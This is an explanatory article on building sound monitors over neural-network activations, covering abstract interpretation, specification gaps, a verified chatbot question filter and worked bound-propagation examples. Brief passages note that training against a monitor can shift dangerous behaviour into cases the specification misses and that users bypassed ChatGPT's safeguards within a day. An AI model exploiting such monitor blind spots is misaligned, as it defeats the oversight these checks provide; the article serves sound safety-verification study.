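# Building safety checks on AI computations that never miss a dangerous case

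## What it means for a check never to miss

Static program analysis is the study of what computer programs do without running them. Some static analysers are guaranteed to raise an alarm if a program contains an error of the kind they look for. The trade-off is that they also raise alarms on some programs without such errors. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2024), a set of lecture notes from Aarhus University, contrasts this with testing, which can reveal errors but cannot show that there are none. An analysis with the right kind of approximation covers every possible execution, not just those somebody thought to test.

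The same guarantee would be valuable for AI systems. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, computes many intermediate values between input and output, and its operators can inspect those values while it runs. A check on them could raise an alarm before the system acts. Most such checks are trained on examples. They sometimes fail, and their measured failure rate holds only for the examples used to measure it. Whether a check on a network's internal computations can offer the static analyser's guarantee depends on what the guarantee covers and how many false alarms the check would raise.

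### Misses, false alarms and the price of soundness

Let x be an input to the network, and let X be the domain of the guarantee, the set of inputs it is claimed to cover. The specification D defines in exact mathematical terms which cases count as dangerous, so D(x) is true when x is a dangerous case. The activations h(x) are the numbers the network computes internally while processing x. A monitor M is a procedure that reads h(x) during the run and either raises an alarm or stays silent.

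A miss is a dangerous case on which the monitor stays silent (a false negative). A false alarm is an alarm on a harmless case (a false positive). The monitor is sound if it has no misses:

for every x in X: if D(x) is true, then M raises an alarm on h(x).

It is complete if it has no false alarms:

for every x in X: if M raises an alarm on h(x), then D(x) is true.

Both definitions are relative to X and D. A monitor that is sound for inputs of up to a thousand words can still miss a dangerous case in a longer input.

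A monitor can be sound but useless. For example, one that raises an alarm on every input satisfies the first formula whatever D is. The US standards institute NIST had to guard against similar empty claims when it wrote rules for recognising sound analysers at a tool exhibition. Its *SATE V Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria* disqualify a tool for a single incorrect finding, but also require it to deliver findings for at least 60% of the buggy places, or 60% of the non-buggy places, in some test case. A tool gets no credit for reporting that a Java program has no buffer overflows (writes past the end of a block of memory), since the Java language already prevents them.

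A sound monitor never misses a dangerous case, so the question is how many false alarms it raises. In its guidance, the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) ranks a missed flaw as usually the most serious error an analysis can make, because it gives the user a false sense of security. But the SEI also acknowledges that missing some flaws may sometimes be better than overwhelming the user.

Some false alarms are out of reach of any improvement to M. Suppose a dangerous input x and a harmless input x′ happen to produce the same activations, h(x) = h(x′). The monitor receives identical numbers both times and has to respond identically, so if it is sound it raises an alarm on both. More generally, write A for the set of activations on which M raises an alarm. Soundness requires A to contain h(x) for every dangerous x in X, and the smallest set that qualifies is

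{ h(x) : x in X and D(x) is true }.

A monitor that alarms on exactly this set is the best sound monitor anyone can build at that point in the network. It is complete only if no harmless input lands in the set. For all but very small networks, X is too large to enumerate and the set has no simple shape, so a practical sound monitor uses a larger set that encloses it and is simple to compute with. This larger set is called an over-approximation, and it contains every value that can occur and usually some that cannot.

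### How static analysers get there

Static analysers over-approximate because a perfect analyser is impossible. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a theorem which implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property. This holds for any property that concerns what programs do, rather than how their text looks, and that some programs have and others lack.

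For example, no analyser can correctly determine, for every program, whether it ever divides by zero. For any program P that contains no division, we can write a new program that runs P and then divides by zero. The new program divides by zero exactly when P finishes, so we could use a perfect analyser to determine whether each such P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

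Rice's theorem implies that no tool can check a non-trivial property of program behaviour and always finish, miss nothing and raise no false alarms. Cousot (2008), in *Abstract Interpretation*, lists the ways a tool can fall short. It may fail to finish on some programs. It may be unsound, as debugging tools are, because they leave out possible executions. Or it may be incomplete and produce false alarms. Analysers that promise no misses accept false alarms, but how many they produce varies a great deal. Rice's theorem concerns all programs at once, and Cousot notes that for particular families of programs and properties, analysers in industrial use produce very few false alarms or none.

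The theory behind these analysers is abstract interpretation, which the French computer scientists Patrick and Radhia Cousot set out in 1977. Its central idea is to run the program on over-approximated sets of values instead of single values. Let z be a compact description of a set, such as "any number from 0 to 3", and let γ(z) be the set of all actual values that fit the description. Let F be one real step of the computation, and F# its abstract counterpart, which turns one description into another. The abstract step is sound if, in the notation of Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*,

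F(γ(z)) ⊆ γ(F#(z)) for every z.

For every value that fits the old description, the result of applying the real step must fit the new description. The abstract step may add values that cannot actually occur, as long as it keeps every value that can.

Soundness of the steps carries over to the whole computation. If F₁ and F₂ are consecutive steps with sound counterparts, then

F₂(F₁(γ(z))) ⊆ F₂(γ(F₁#(z))) ⊆ γ(F₂#(F₁#(z))),

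and the same argument extends the chain to any length. An engineer can therefore prove each kind of step sound once, separately, and use it a million times.

Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* illustrates the idea with a shopping bill. Four items cost €2.25, €2.95, €3.65 and €5.35, and a shopper wants to be certain of staying within a €15 budget while adding only whole numbers. Rounding every price up gives 3 + 3 + 4 + 6 = 16. This rounding is sound because the real total can never exceed the rounded total, so if the rounded total is within the budget, the real total is too. Here the rounded total is over the budget, so the check raises an alarm, but the alarm is false because the real total is €14.20. Rounding up to the next half euro instead gives 2.50 + 3 + 4 + 5.50 = 15, which is within the budget. This removes the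 false alarm but makes the addition slightly harder.

If the shopper instead rounds each price to the nearest euro, the total is 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14. This is 20 cents below the true total and closer to it than either of the sound estimates. But with a budget of €14, this check passes a bill that is over budget. A check can therefore be more accurate than a sound one in nearly every case and still miss a dangerous case.

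No choice of abstraction is best for all purposes. Gu and colleagues explain that intervals take little computation but give loose bounds, while polyhedra, regions with flat faces that can record how values depend on each other, give tighter bounds but take much more computation. Whichever the designer picks, someone has to prove the inclusion above for every z, which has long been slow work for experts. Gu and colleagues had a language model propose abstract steps and an automatic solver test them. The solver either proved a proposal sound for all z or returned a counterexample, which the language model used to try again. The guarantee rests on the solver's proof, so it holds even though the language model is unreliable.

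### Neural networks, activations and probes

A neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, and usually applies a simple fixed function to each sum. The results, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer. Training sets the weights. In a language model, the first list of numbers encodes a piece of text, and there are many layers with thousands of activations each.

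Urban's example is a toy network small enough to follow by hand. It takes six measurements relevant to landing an aircraft, including weight, speed and wind, and recommends either landing or going around for another attempt. It has four layers of three activations each, followed by two outputs, and the larger output determines the recommendation. Its fixed function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The specification requires the first output to exceed the second for all inputs between −1 and 1.

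An interval analysis starts from those input ranges. The weighted sum for the first activation can be anything from −2.90 to 6.14, and the ReLU turns this into 0 to 6.14. Urban carries the ranges through all the layers this way and finds that the first output minus the second lies between −6171.35 and 5000. Since that range includes negative numbers, the analysis raises an alarm.

The alarm is false. An exact calculation with the same weights shows that the difference stays above 190 for every input in the domain. The large negative figure arises because the intervals don't capture how activations depend on one another. One activation in the last of the four layers would reach its computed maximum of 191.11 only if one value in the previous layer were at its highest while its two neighbours were zero. This never happens, because all three grow with the same inputs. The error is of the same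 kind as the rounding in the shopping bill, but much larger.

A network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of operations and always finishes, so Rice's theorem does not rule out finding an exact answer in principle. The difficulty is the amount of computation required. Each ReLU splits the calculation into two cases, one for a negative sum and one for a positive sum. The toy network's twelve ReLUs allow at most 2¹², or 4,096, combinations, which a computer can go through quickly. A network with a thousand ReLUs allows up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, too many for any computer to go through one by one.

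Most monitors on activations do no such calculation. They use a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from the activations. A linear probe computes a score

s(h) = w·h + b,

where w holds one weight for each activation, w·h is the weighted sum and b is a constant. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold t. Training chooses w and b so that the scores separate examples labelled dangerous from examples labelled harmless. This can work very well on average, but nothing in the procedure delivers the first formula, which ranges over every x in X, whereas training ranges over the examples. Lowering t removes misses and adds false alarms. Far enough down, the probe becomes the monitor that always rings.

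### One run before the monitor, all runs in the guarantee

A monitor's guarantee covers every run in the domain, including those that have not happened. The monitor reads the activations of the current run exactly, but it could still misclassify other runs, even if it has caught every one of a million dangerous runs so far.

Runtime verification is the field that studies monitors for ordinary software. A monitor follows a single execution step by step until it can give a verdict. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as trading exhaustiveness for scalability, and adds that it also works on systems for which nobody has a model.

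In some cases, a monitor can be sound just by reading the computation's numbers exactly. If D is a condition on the numbers the monitor reads, such as "the third activation in layer ten exceeds 5", a simple comparison never misses. If D concerns the network's output on the current input, the monitor can let the computation finish and check the result before anyone acts on it. The monitor has to approximate when D involves something the run does not contain, such as the outputs on slightly altered inputs or what the system might do in future circumstances.

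There are two ways to obtain the guarantee. The designer can prove in advance that the alarm set A contains h(x) for every dangerous x in X, so the monitor only needs a quick membership test at run time. Or the monitor can compute over a set while the system runs. It starts from a description that covers the present values and all the alternatives that matter, applies sound abstract steps, and raises an alarm unless the resulting set contains nothing dangerous. Without either, a monitor that reads activations gives no guarantee, even if it is built from recorded activations and raises an alarm when the present values look unfamiliar.

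A specification can also be impossible to monitor. Amara and colleagues give the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant". A grant may still arrive however long a request has waited, so no finite observation can establish a violation. If the specification adds "within 5 time units", a violation is definite once that time has passed without a grant.

*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) proves a stricter limit. Suppose a monitor must report every violation and every satisfaction of a property, and its verdicts must be final and correct. If finite runs count as well as infinite ones, this is possible only for properties that all runs satisfy or that none do. The proof considers the empty run, in which nothing has happened yet. That run already satisfies or violates the property, so the monitor must give a verdict before the first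 event. Because the verdict is final, it must be correct for every run. A safety monitor avoids this limit because it only has to report violations, and its silence doesn't have to guarantee that none will occur later.

### Worst-case, neighbourhood and statistical guarantees

A claim that a check "never misses" can rest on a worst-case proof, a bound that holds for inputs near the current one, or a statistical bound. These differ in which inputs they cover, so a reader should first find out which inputs the claim covers.

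A worst-case proof covers every input in X. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification for all inputs in a domain. In the formulation of Gu and colleagues, it must establish f(φ) ⊆ ψ, where f is the network, φ the set of admissible inputs and ψ the set of acceptable outputs. Such a proof holds even against an adversary who searches X for the worst input, but its guarantee can fail if X is wrong or the mathematical model differs from the real system. The second problem has long been familiar in static analysis. Smaragdakis (2016) observes that analyses that are sound for a restricted model of a programming language are typically unsound for the full language. Disclosing assumptions is a partial remedy. According to Electronic Design's *What's the Difference Between Sound and Unsound Static Analysis?*, a sound tool usually reports the assumptions it makes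 so that others can verify them by separate means.

A neighbourhood bound covers only inputs close to the present one. For an input x₀ and a radius ε it has the form

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε: D(x) is false,

where ‖x − x₀‖ is the distance between the two inputs. The set is small, so the bound is usually much tighter than one over the whole domain, but the verifier has to compute it afresh for each new input. Large numbers of these bounds do not add up to a worst-case proof. In the landing example, a box reaching 0.1 in each direction around one input fills a tenth of the range in each of six dimensions, or one millionth of the domain. A thousand such boxes cover at most a thousandth of it, and with more inputs the fraction shrinks very fast. A monitor that computes the bound during every run, and raises an alarm whenever the computation fails to establish it, is in a better position.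 It is sound on all of X for one particular specification, namely that some dangerous input lies within ε of the present one.

A statistical bound limits how often misses occur but does not rule them out. Suppose a tester draws n dangerous cases independently from some distribution and the monitor catches all of them. If the true miss rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 cases without a miss, the tester can be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most about 0.1%. Over a million dangerous cases in deployment, this still allows a thousand misses. The bound also holds only if future cases come from the distribution the tester sampled, and an attacker looking for misses will deliberately choose cases that don't. A statistical bound may be adequate for ordinary use with no adversary, and it takes far less work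 than either of the others because it requires no analysis of the network.

### "Sound" in the opposite sense

Some authors use "sound" for the reverse guarantee, that every alarm is genuine. SEI defines a sound static analysis tool as one that gives no false alarms and a complete tool as one that finds every violation. This usage is also standard in runtime verification. Aceto and colleagues call a monitor sound when all its verdicts are correct and "violation-complete" when it catches every violation. Amara and colleagues still used the term this way in November 2026.

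Both traditions start from the same idea of soundness. NIST defines it as every finding being correct, whether the finding is "buggy" or "not buggy". Smaragdakis expresses it as a formula, under which an analysis is sound if whatever it reports about a program is true. Soundness therefore excludes misses for static analysers of the Cousot type, which report that a program is free of errors, and excludes false alarms for monitors that report violations.

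| Source | Term for "no misses" | Term for "no false alarms" |
|---|---|---|
| Cousot | sound | complete |
| SEI | complete | sound |
| Aceto and colleagues | violation-complete | sound |
| NIST | sound, if the findings are "not buggy" | sound, if the findings are "buggy" |

The trivially sound monitor also differs between the two senses. A monitor that always raises an alarm is sound in the Cousot sense, while one that never gives a verdict is sound in the sense of Aceto and colleagues, who point out that soundness alone lets anyone "monitor" any property. When a paper on neural networks claims a sound monitor, the quickest way to tell which sense applies is to check in the formal statement whether danger implies an alarm or an alarm implies danger.

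## Writing down what counts as dangerous

A sound check never misses a case that satisfies the specification D. If D leaves out some kind of danger, the check can miss every instance of it even though the proof is correct. Suppose a company proves that its monitor catches every request for a recipe for any of fifty listed poisons. The monitor could still miss a request for a recipe for a poison that isn't on the list.

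Let T stand for the danger people actually care about. T usually exists only as a shared understanding, perhaps with some examples, and D is what somebody wrote down in its place. Soundness carries over from D to T if D covers all of T:

for every x in X: if T(x) is true, then D(x) is true.

D may be wider than T, but then the check raises some extra false alarms. This is over-approximation again, applied to the specification instead of the computation. A verifier cannot check that D contains all of T, because T has no mathematical form. People have to judge that, and the difficulty depends mostly on what D describes.

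### Outputs, inputs and mechanisms

The easiest specifications are conditions on output numbers. ACAS Xu, a standard test case, is a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each takes five numbers describing the situation and computes five scores, and the advisory with the lowest score wins. A specification might forbid "turn left" while another aircraft is close on the left. If R is the set of such situations and y₁ is the score for "turn left",

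D(x) is true when x is in R and y₁ ≤ yⱼ for every other advisory j.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of ten properties of these networks, which make 186 proof tasks. The formula is exact, but it is about scores, not collisions. Whether a turn avoids the other aircraft depends on speeds, wind and pilots, and somebody had to work that out before choosing R.

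A language model's output is a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. A rule about which tokens may appear is exact, and a program can enforce it by comparing strings, but the rule doesn't capture what the text means. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, instructed the open chatbot Vicuna to answer every medical question with one fixed sentence declining to give advice, and then searched its replies for that sentence. Several replies contained the sentence, and so met a specification that requires it, but went on to give explicit medical advice.

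A specification can also describe a region of inputs on which the network must give a single answer. For image classifiers, the region is usually a box around a known picture. For example, if every pixel differs by at most ε from a photograph of a stop sign, the answer must still be "stop sign". Every point in the box is a picture, so the proof covers inputs that could occur. But the box is a crude substitute for "pictures that show a stop sign", because a large box includes pictures nobody could recognise and a small one leaves out the same sign seen from another angle.

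Some designers train a second network to better define which inputs a proof should cover. In one benchmark from the 2026 competition, a generative model has learned what slanted handwritten digits look like. The proof covers the images this model can produce from a given digit within a bounded range of settings. It doesn't cover slanted digits that the model cannot produce, and nobody can say in advance which digits those are.

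Until 2026, the competition's format for giving specifications to verifiers could not express some properties that link a network's outputs to its inputs, or any that involve sines and cosines. Benchmark designers worked around this by adding layers that copied the network's inputs to its output or calculated the missing functions. The verifier treats such a layer as part of the network, but a mistake in it is a mistake in the specification. Ladner and colleagues report that a new version of the format, released in 2026, handles nonlinear operations and several networks at once.

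Conditions on activations are as easy to write as conditions on outputs. It is much harder to name a mechanism, such as whatever inside the network represents its own advice as harmful. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, consider requiring that an AI never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. They point out that verifying this would take a reliable way of extracting beliefs from the system. What engineers can do is find a direction w in the activations that goes with the supposed belief on examples, and write

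D(x) is true when w·h(x) + b > t.

A monitor can evaluate this formula without error, but whether the direction still corresponds to the belief on untested inputs is an empirical question that the formula does not answer.

Another approach is to turn the mechanism into ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes an automated procedure that extracted the algorithm from a network trained to add numbers and wrote it as a Python program. The researchers then used Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training set. The specification captures exactly what is wanted because addition has a clear definition. The proof covers only the program, so an operator has to either run the program in place of the network or prove that the two always agree. Tegmark calls this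 a toy example, and few of the tasks people give a language model are as clearly defined as addition.

### Meanings

Many of the dangers people worry about depend on what an output means. A user might ask a chatbot whether it is safe to take certain painkillers with a glass of wine. Whether the answer is harmful depends on the drug, the dose and the user's liver. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a robust formal version of "never give harmful advice" would need a very detailed model of the world. They add that "harm" is vague, that people disagree about edge cases, and that lying and following instructions raise similar problems. "Deceptive" is arguably harder to define than "harmful", because it depends on what the speaker believes and what the listener will conclude, as well as on the facts.

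The usual workaround is to use a proxy, something measurable that tends to accompany the danger. Proxies can work well until somebody optimises against them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, if developers train a model to avoid a monitor's alarms, the training may remove the dangerous behaviour or move it to cases that D does not cover.

### A verified filter for questions to a chatbot

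Casadio and colleagues have made the fullest attempt to write a specification about meaning and prove that a system meets it. Some laws require a chatbot to disclose that it is not human when a user asks. The researchers propose a filter in front of the chatbot that recognises this question and sends it to a simple rule-based system, which can be relied on to answer truthfully. They built a second filter for medical questions, which a chatbot should perhaps not answer at all.

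T is therefore "the user is asking whether this is a robot", and people can ask that in endless ways. The researchers started from 6,800 labelled sentences, of which 2,720 ask the question, 3,400 do not, and 680 are ambiguous. They counted the ambiguous ones as asking, which makes D wider than T on purpose. The method has five steps:

1. **Perturb.** Programs make variants of each sentence that asks the question. Some have typing errors ("Are you a robt?"), some have missing, repeated or reordered words, and some are rephrasings by a language model.
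2. **Embed.** An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Training encourages the model to place sentences with similar meanings close together.
3. **Draw a box.** The smallest and largest values in each coordinate, taken over a sentence and its variants, define the smallest hyper-rectangle (a box in many dimensions) that contains them all.
4. **Train.** A small classifier learns to separate the two classes. During training, an algorithm searches each box for the points the classifier handles worst and adds them to the lesson.
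5. **Prove.** A verifier tries to show that the classifier answers "asks" at every point of the box.

If v₀ to vₙ are the embeddings of a sentence and its n variants, the box is

B = { z : minᵢ vᵢⱼ ≤ zⱼ ≤ maxᵢ vᵢⱼ for every coordinate j },

and the verifier has to establish that

for every z in B: N_asks(z) > N_other(z),

where N_asks and N_other are the classifier's two output scores. A box is a loose wrapping for a cloud of points. The convex hull, the tightest wrapping without dents, would be better but takes too much computation in many dimensions. The researchers rotate the coordinates first so that the boxes fit more closely.

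The proof covers only the small classifier, because the embedding models were far too large for the verifiers available (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023, *ANTONIO*).

A version of this problem, called safeNLP, has been part of the verification competition since 2024. In the 2026 edition, each embedding has 30 coordinates, and the classifier has one hidden layer of 128 units and two outputs. One such classifier handles robot questions and another handles medical questions. The benchmark contains 1,080 specifications, each requiring a proof for one box. A verifier gets 20 seconds for each, for a total of six hours, which is the competition's limit.

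The paper reports two main measures. Verifiability is the percentage of boxes for which the verifier finds a proof. Generalisability is the percentage of a large set of generated variants that fall inside the boxes. The researchers also compared the boxes with cubes of a fixed size around each sentence, drawn without regard to meaning.

| Region around each sentence | Robot questions: verifiability | Robot questions: generalisability | Medical questions: verifiability | Medical questions: generalisability |
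|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny cube (ε = 0.005) | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Larger cube (ε = 0.05) | 1.79% | 38.47% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Box around variants, ordinary training | 11.69% | 47.67% | 61.57% | 28.74% |
| Box around variants, training on worst points | 45.12% | 47.67% | 82.24% | 28.74% |

The first row comes from a less precise verifier than the others, so its proof rates are, if anything, too low. Tiny cubes are easy to verify but nearly empty. For example, only ten of 11,209 medical variants fell inside one. Boxes shaped to fit the variants did better than cubes of similar volume, and training on the worst points greatly improved the proof rates.

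The generalisability figures in the table count variants in every box, including boxes without a proof. A later experiment counted only variants in boxes with a proof. With the best classifier, these made up 21.65% of the variants of robot questions and 70.6% of the variants of medical questions. Even these figures may overstate how well the method generalises, because the variants counted seem to be the same ones that determined the boxes. That would explain why the percentages nearly match the share of boxes proved (21.89% and 73.47%).

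In an ordinary test, the same kind of classifier caught about 94% of variants of held-out robot questions. The filter therefore performs far better than anyone can prove, and for roughly four variants in five the evidence is a measured rate, not a guarantee.

### The embedding gap

The proof is about points in an embedding space, but users type sentences, which the embedding model maps to points. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. Most points don't correspond to any sentence, and nobody can run the embedding model backwards to list the sentences whose points fall in a box. In 2023 Casadio and colleagues had already described proofs on small balls around sentences as "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless", because the balls are unlikely to contain any sentence beyond the original.

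A box can also contain sentences with a different meaning. When Vicuna was asked to rephrase a message in which a user says they like chatting to humans and asks "are you one?", it produced a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation. If the embedding of that question lies in the box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will treat it as asking whether the listener is a robot. The researchers found sentences that do not ask the relevant question in 3 of the 3,400 boxes for robot questions and in none of the 989 boxes for medical questions. These counts are minimums because the search covered only sentences that somebody had generated and labelled.

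If a harmless question falls inside a box drawn around dangerous ones, this filter raises a false alarm and the user receives an unnecessary disclosure. The same kind of error would be much worse if designers drew boxes around harmless questions and let everything inside them through, because a dangerous question in one of those boxes would pass with a proof that the classifier labels it harmless.

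The boxes also omit some sentences that do ask the question. The filter can miss these even when it works as designed, because the classifier's answer is guaranteed only inside the proved boxes. Wider boxes would omit fewer such sentences, but the verifier can rarely prove wider boxes. When the researchers drew one box around all the sentences that ask the question and shrank it to exclude known counterexamples, it contained 50.91% of the variants and the proof failed.

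The variants themselves can be wrong, even before any geometry is involved. For example, Vicuna rephrased the medical query "Hair loss!" as "Baldness is upon thee!" Two annotators checked 290 pairs of original and altered sentences. For the language model's rephrasings of the robot data, one judged that the label still applied in 78% of cases, and the other in 70%. Across all pairs, they agreed poorly on labels, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Part of the problem is that T itself is unclear. People do not fully agree on which sentences ask whether the speaker is talking to a robot, a far simpler concept than deception.

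### When a trained model supplies the labels

Engineers who cannot write a formula for T often train a model L to recognise it. This labeller might be a probe on activations or a large language model that reads the whole conversation. The engineers can then define D(x) as "L marks x as dangerous". Because L is a fixed function, this definition is a mathematical specification, and a verifier can in principle prove a monitor sound with respect to it.

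Such a proof has a precise and limited effect. Any real danger that the monitor misses must be one that L marked as harmless:

{ missed dangers } ⊆ { x : T(x) is true and L marks x as harmless }.

The proof ensures that the monitor misses a dangerous case only if the labeller, L, also misses it. If tests suggest that L misses 2% of dangerous cases, the monitor may miss up to 2% as well, and the 2% is only a statistical estimate.

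In the extreme case, the same probe is both the monitor and the labeller. The monitor is then sound and complete even if the probe's weights are random. Anyone judging a claim of zero misses should therefore ask where the labels came from before reading the proof.

A proof relative to a labeller can still be useful. If L is too slow to run on every conversation and the monitor is fast, a proof that the monitor catches every case L labels dangerous lets auditors concentrate on L. They can also make L cautious, as Casadio and colleagues did with their ambiguous sentences, and accept more false alarms.

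Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0, for none, to 7, for one that captures everything humans might want in every context. At level 2, a black-box AI interprets a rule written in plain language. At level 4, the top of the specification is formal logic, and neural networks connect some of its terms to states of the world. In a rule such as "never give penicillin to an allergic patient", the logic would define "never" exactly, and a trained network would decide who is allergic. Any missed cases would then come from the network failing to recognize an allergy. More data may not prevent these errors. Dalrymple and colleagues note that when researchers try to learn human preferences from data, most kinds of data fit several different accounts of those preferences, even in unlimited quantity.

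The paper also suggests using AI to search for cases where two candidate specifications disagree, so that people can decide which is right. This finds errors in D, but it cannot show that none remain, and it misses any error that both specifications share.

### Can anyone specify the dangers of advanced AI?

Dalrymple and colleagues think the problem is hard but worth working on directly. Their position paper, whose seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Tegmark, proposes a programme called guaranteed safe AI. In this programme, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't, which other people can check. With a world model, the specification can be about outcomes,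 so for ACAS Xu it could be "no collision" instead of "no left turn".

Their main argument is that testing has limits. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

The recipe already works for small physical systems. One benchmark in the 2026 competition has nine control tasks in which two to six numbers describe the state of the system. Each network to be verified includes the controller, the equations of motion and the safety limits. The verifier has to prove, for every state in a bounded region, that the limits hold and that a system that starts safe stays safe. Another benchmark, for a quadrotor drone, replaces the equations of motion with a neural network trained to approximate them. A proof there applies to the approximation and may not hold for the real drone, so the world model has the same problem as the labeller.

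Critics doubt that this extends to the dangers that motivated the proposal. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that some proposals need biology that amounts to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", and that researchers do not yet understand all human DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues, however, list building DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the tasks that need no complex specification.

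Both can be right, because the specifications differ. If the specification is a fixed list of pathogens, D is little more than a comparison of strings. If it is "any sequence that could cause serious harm", D requires predicting what an unfamiliar sequence will do in a human body. The list can be written today, but it offers little protection against someone who uses AI to design a pathogen not on it.

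The broader objection is that the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound weakens quickly. If ε is 0.001, it falls to about 37% after a thousand steps.

They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. This doesn't seem to follow, because a planner only needs to predict well along its chosen path and can correct course on the way, whereas a proof has to cover every path the system might take. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets others inspect them. That is a good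 reason to write the assumptions down, but it does not show that the resulting bound will be tight enough to use.

People are the hardest part of the world to model. The paper proposes specifying a set of things they might do and requiring safety for every one, rather than predicting what they will do. This is another over-approximation, and it is sound if the set is large enough. But for a chatbot, the set would have to include every use a reader might make of an answer, and almost any useful answer can help somebody do harm. Such a check would probably flag most conversations.

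Specifying the whole system can be easier than specifying its components. For example, engineers can formally define a collision, though nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. This helps with cars and drones, where the harm is a physical event, but much less with advice or persuasion, whose harm depends on what people later do and believe.

Proponents also expect AI to do much of the work, and AI systems have become much better at proving theorems since 2024. This progress makes the verifier less of an obstacle. It helps less with the specification, because a proof assistant can confirm that a conclusion follows from D but can't check D against T. Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write formally verified software, but says that doing so is no substitute for work on AI safety, and that building such tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

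Tegmark proposes making it illegal to release artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds, a weaker requirement than proof. He compares this to the rules for selling drugs. Drug regulators rely largely on trials, in which doctors judge case by case whether a patient was harmed, and do not require a derivation from the laws of biology. Setting a bound of that kind still requires an agreed understanding of harm, but nobody has to turn it into a formula first.

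## Computing a bound that covers every case

When a specification requires a number to stay below a threshold, a verifier needs an upper bound on that number over the whole domain. The bound may be higher than the true maximum, as long as it is below the threshold.

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show how the standard methods compute such a bound. The inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and the network computes

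z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂,

h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂),

s = h₁ + h₂.

The output s is a danger score, and any s > 2.5 is dangerous under the specification. The network's highest possible score is 2, reached for example at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so the network is safe.

### Interval arithmetic

Carrying ranges through the small network, as in the landing example, gives:

- z₁ = x₁ + x₂ lies in [−1 − 1, 1 + 1] = [−2, 2].
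- z₂ = x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1 − 1, 1 + 1] = [−2, 2].
- h₁ and h₂ each lie in [0, 2], because the ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.
- s = h₁ + h₂ lies in [0, 4].

Since 4 is above 2.5, the check raises an alarm, and the alarm is false. The score could only reach 4 if h₁ and h₂ were both 2. But h₁ is 2 only when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and then h₂ is 0.

In work on neural networks this method is known as interval bound propagation. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, give the rule for one layer. Suppose a layer computes v = Wx + b, and each entry of x lies between the matching entries of l and u. Let c = (l + u)/2 be the centre of the ranges and r = (u − l)/2 their half-width. Then

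Wc + b − |W|r ≤ v ≤ Wc + b + |W|r,

where |W| is W with every weight made positive. A ReLU turns the range [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

The rule is sound because a weighted sum is largest when each input is at the end of its range that increases the sum, and |W|r is the total of those increases. The ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, so applying it to the ends of the old range gives the ends of the new one. The computation takes about twice as long as running the network once.

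Each step gives an exact bound if the quantities it combines vary independently, but a looser one when they share a cause, as h₁ and h₂ do here.

Smaller input ranges reduce the loss. If x₂ lies in [a, b], then h₁ is at most 1 + b and h₂ is at most 1 − a, so s ≤ 2 + (b − a). Cutting the range of x₂ into four slices of width 0.5 gives s ≤ 2.5 on each, which is just low enough for the network to pass the check. This becomes impractical with many inputs, since cutting the range of each of 100 inputs into four would produce 4¹⁰⁰ boxes.

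### Linear bounds

A verifier can keep track of shared causes by bounding each activation with a formula in the inputs instead of a number. Weighted sums are already linear formulas, so only the ReLU needs an approximation. On the range [−2, 2], the ReLU rises from 0 at one end to 2 at the other, and the straight line joining those two points is (z + 2)/2. The ReLU's graph bends upwards, so it never rises above this line:

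ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2)/2 for every z in [−2, 2].

Applying this to both ReLUs gives

s ≤ (z₁ + 2)/2 + (z₂ + 2)/2

= (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2

= x₁ + 2

≤ 3.

The two x₂ terms cancel, so the bound improves from 4 to 3. But 3 is still above 2.5, so this is another false alarm. The remaining error comes from the gap between the line and the ReLU. For example, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, z₁ and z₂ are both 1, and the line gives an upper bound of 1.5 for each activation when the actual value is 1.

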